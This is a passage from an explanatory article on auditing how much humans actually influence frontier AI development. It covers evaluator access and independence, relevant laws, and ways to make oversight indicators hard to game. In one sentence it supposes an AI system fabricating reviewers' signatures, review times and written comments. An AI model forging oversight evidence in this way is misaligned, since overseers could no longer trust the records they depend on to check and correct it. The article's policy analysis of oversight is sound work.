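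Assessors especially need access to conversations to measure human influence. Without Slack messages, they could not recheck an index like Anthropic's at OpenAI, or see whether researchers argued with an AI system's plan before adopting it. Interviews could fill part of the gap, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes a restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that information is missing.

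Both companies also choose their evaluators. An organisation that publishes a harsh report may worry that no company will invite it back, even if its pay doesn't depend on the findings. Bodkin and colleagues note that few companies build frontier AI, so evaluators have few alternatives. They think compulsory external audits would be a strong remedy if the company couldn't pick the auditor.

### What the law requires

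Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite both state laws as examples of rules that are leading AI companies to adopt more formal procedures. But they know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires evidence of human understanding for development to continue.

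Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer. It calls for high-risk systems to be understandable to the people overseeing them, but doesn't specify how much those people must understand. Regulators in some other industries do examine people, such as nuclear plant operators, who need a licence. Bodkin and colleagues caution that nuclear plants work on well-understood principles, while much of an AI model's behaviour remains unexplained even to its developers.

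A legal duty may achieve little if companies decide whether it applies to them, as employers do under New York City's law on automated hiring. A law requiring audits of human influence would need an outside body to decide who must comply.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Averaging several indicators reduces noise. In the example of the 1,000 firms, averaging three independent indicators, each with a noise standard deviation of 10, raises k from 0.5 to 0.75. But a firm can still inflate whichever indicator is easiest to fake. If it adds 30 points to one of the three, its average rises by 10.

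The regulator could score each firm by its lowest indicator instead, so that a firm would gain nothing by inflating just one. Chance errors would then lower honest firms' scores by about 8.5 points on average, so she would have to reduce the pass mark. Manheim warns that somebody must also work out how people could game each new measure. Adding measures does not help if the same trick defeats all of them. For example, an AI system that fabricates signatures could also fabricate review times and written comments.

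Keeping an indicator secret makes it harder for firms to game, but it also prevents journalists and voters from checking it, and a regulator could change it to favour a friend. Because secrecy doesn't last, Manheim considers secret measures more useful when the regulator uses them once and then replaces them. He also notes that officials who are judged by the results have a reason to cheat.

A public lottery could keep some of the benefits of both. A regulator might publish ten measures in January and draw three of them in December. Each measure would have a 30% chance of counting, so faking any one of them would usually be wasted effort, and anyone could verify the draw and recalculate the scores. Comprehension audits rely on the same principle, because everyone knows the rules but nobody knows which contribution the auditors will choose. However, a firm that improved on the seven measures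 left out would get no credit that year and might reasonably call the system unfair.

Companies' secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic argues that some of the information its evaluators see could help malicious actors or competitors, which is a fair reason not to publish it. But the company may want to redact the same evidence that outsiders would need to check an evaluator's conclusion. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent.

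Safeguards also use up the reviewing time they are meant to protect. Suppose the agency whose reviewers have 4,000 minutes spends 10% of them on seeded files and on recording first answers. If changes are proportional to reading time, reviewers will change 108 real decisions instead of 120. Losing 12 changes may be worth it to find out whether the other 108 are genuine, but repeating the exercise every month would lose more changes than doing it occasionally.

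Manheim advises dropping an indicator when it would do more harm than good. For a sign-off rate, that might mean removing it from league tables and bonus schemes but keeping the signatures, which still record who approved a decision if someone later needs to ask why.
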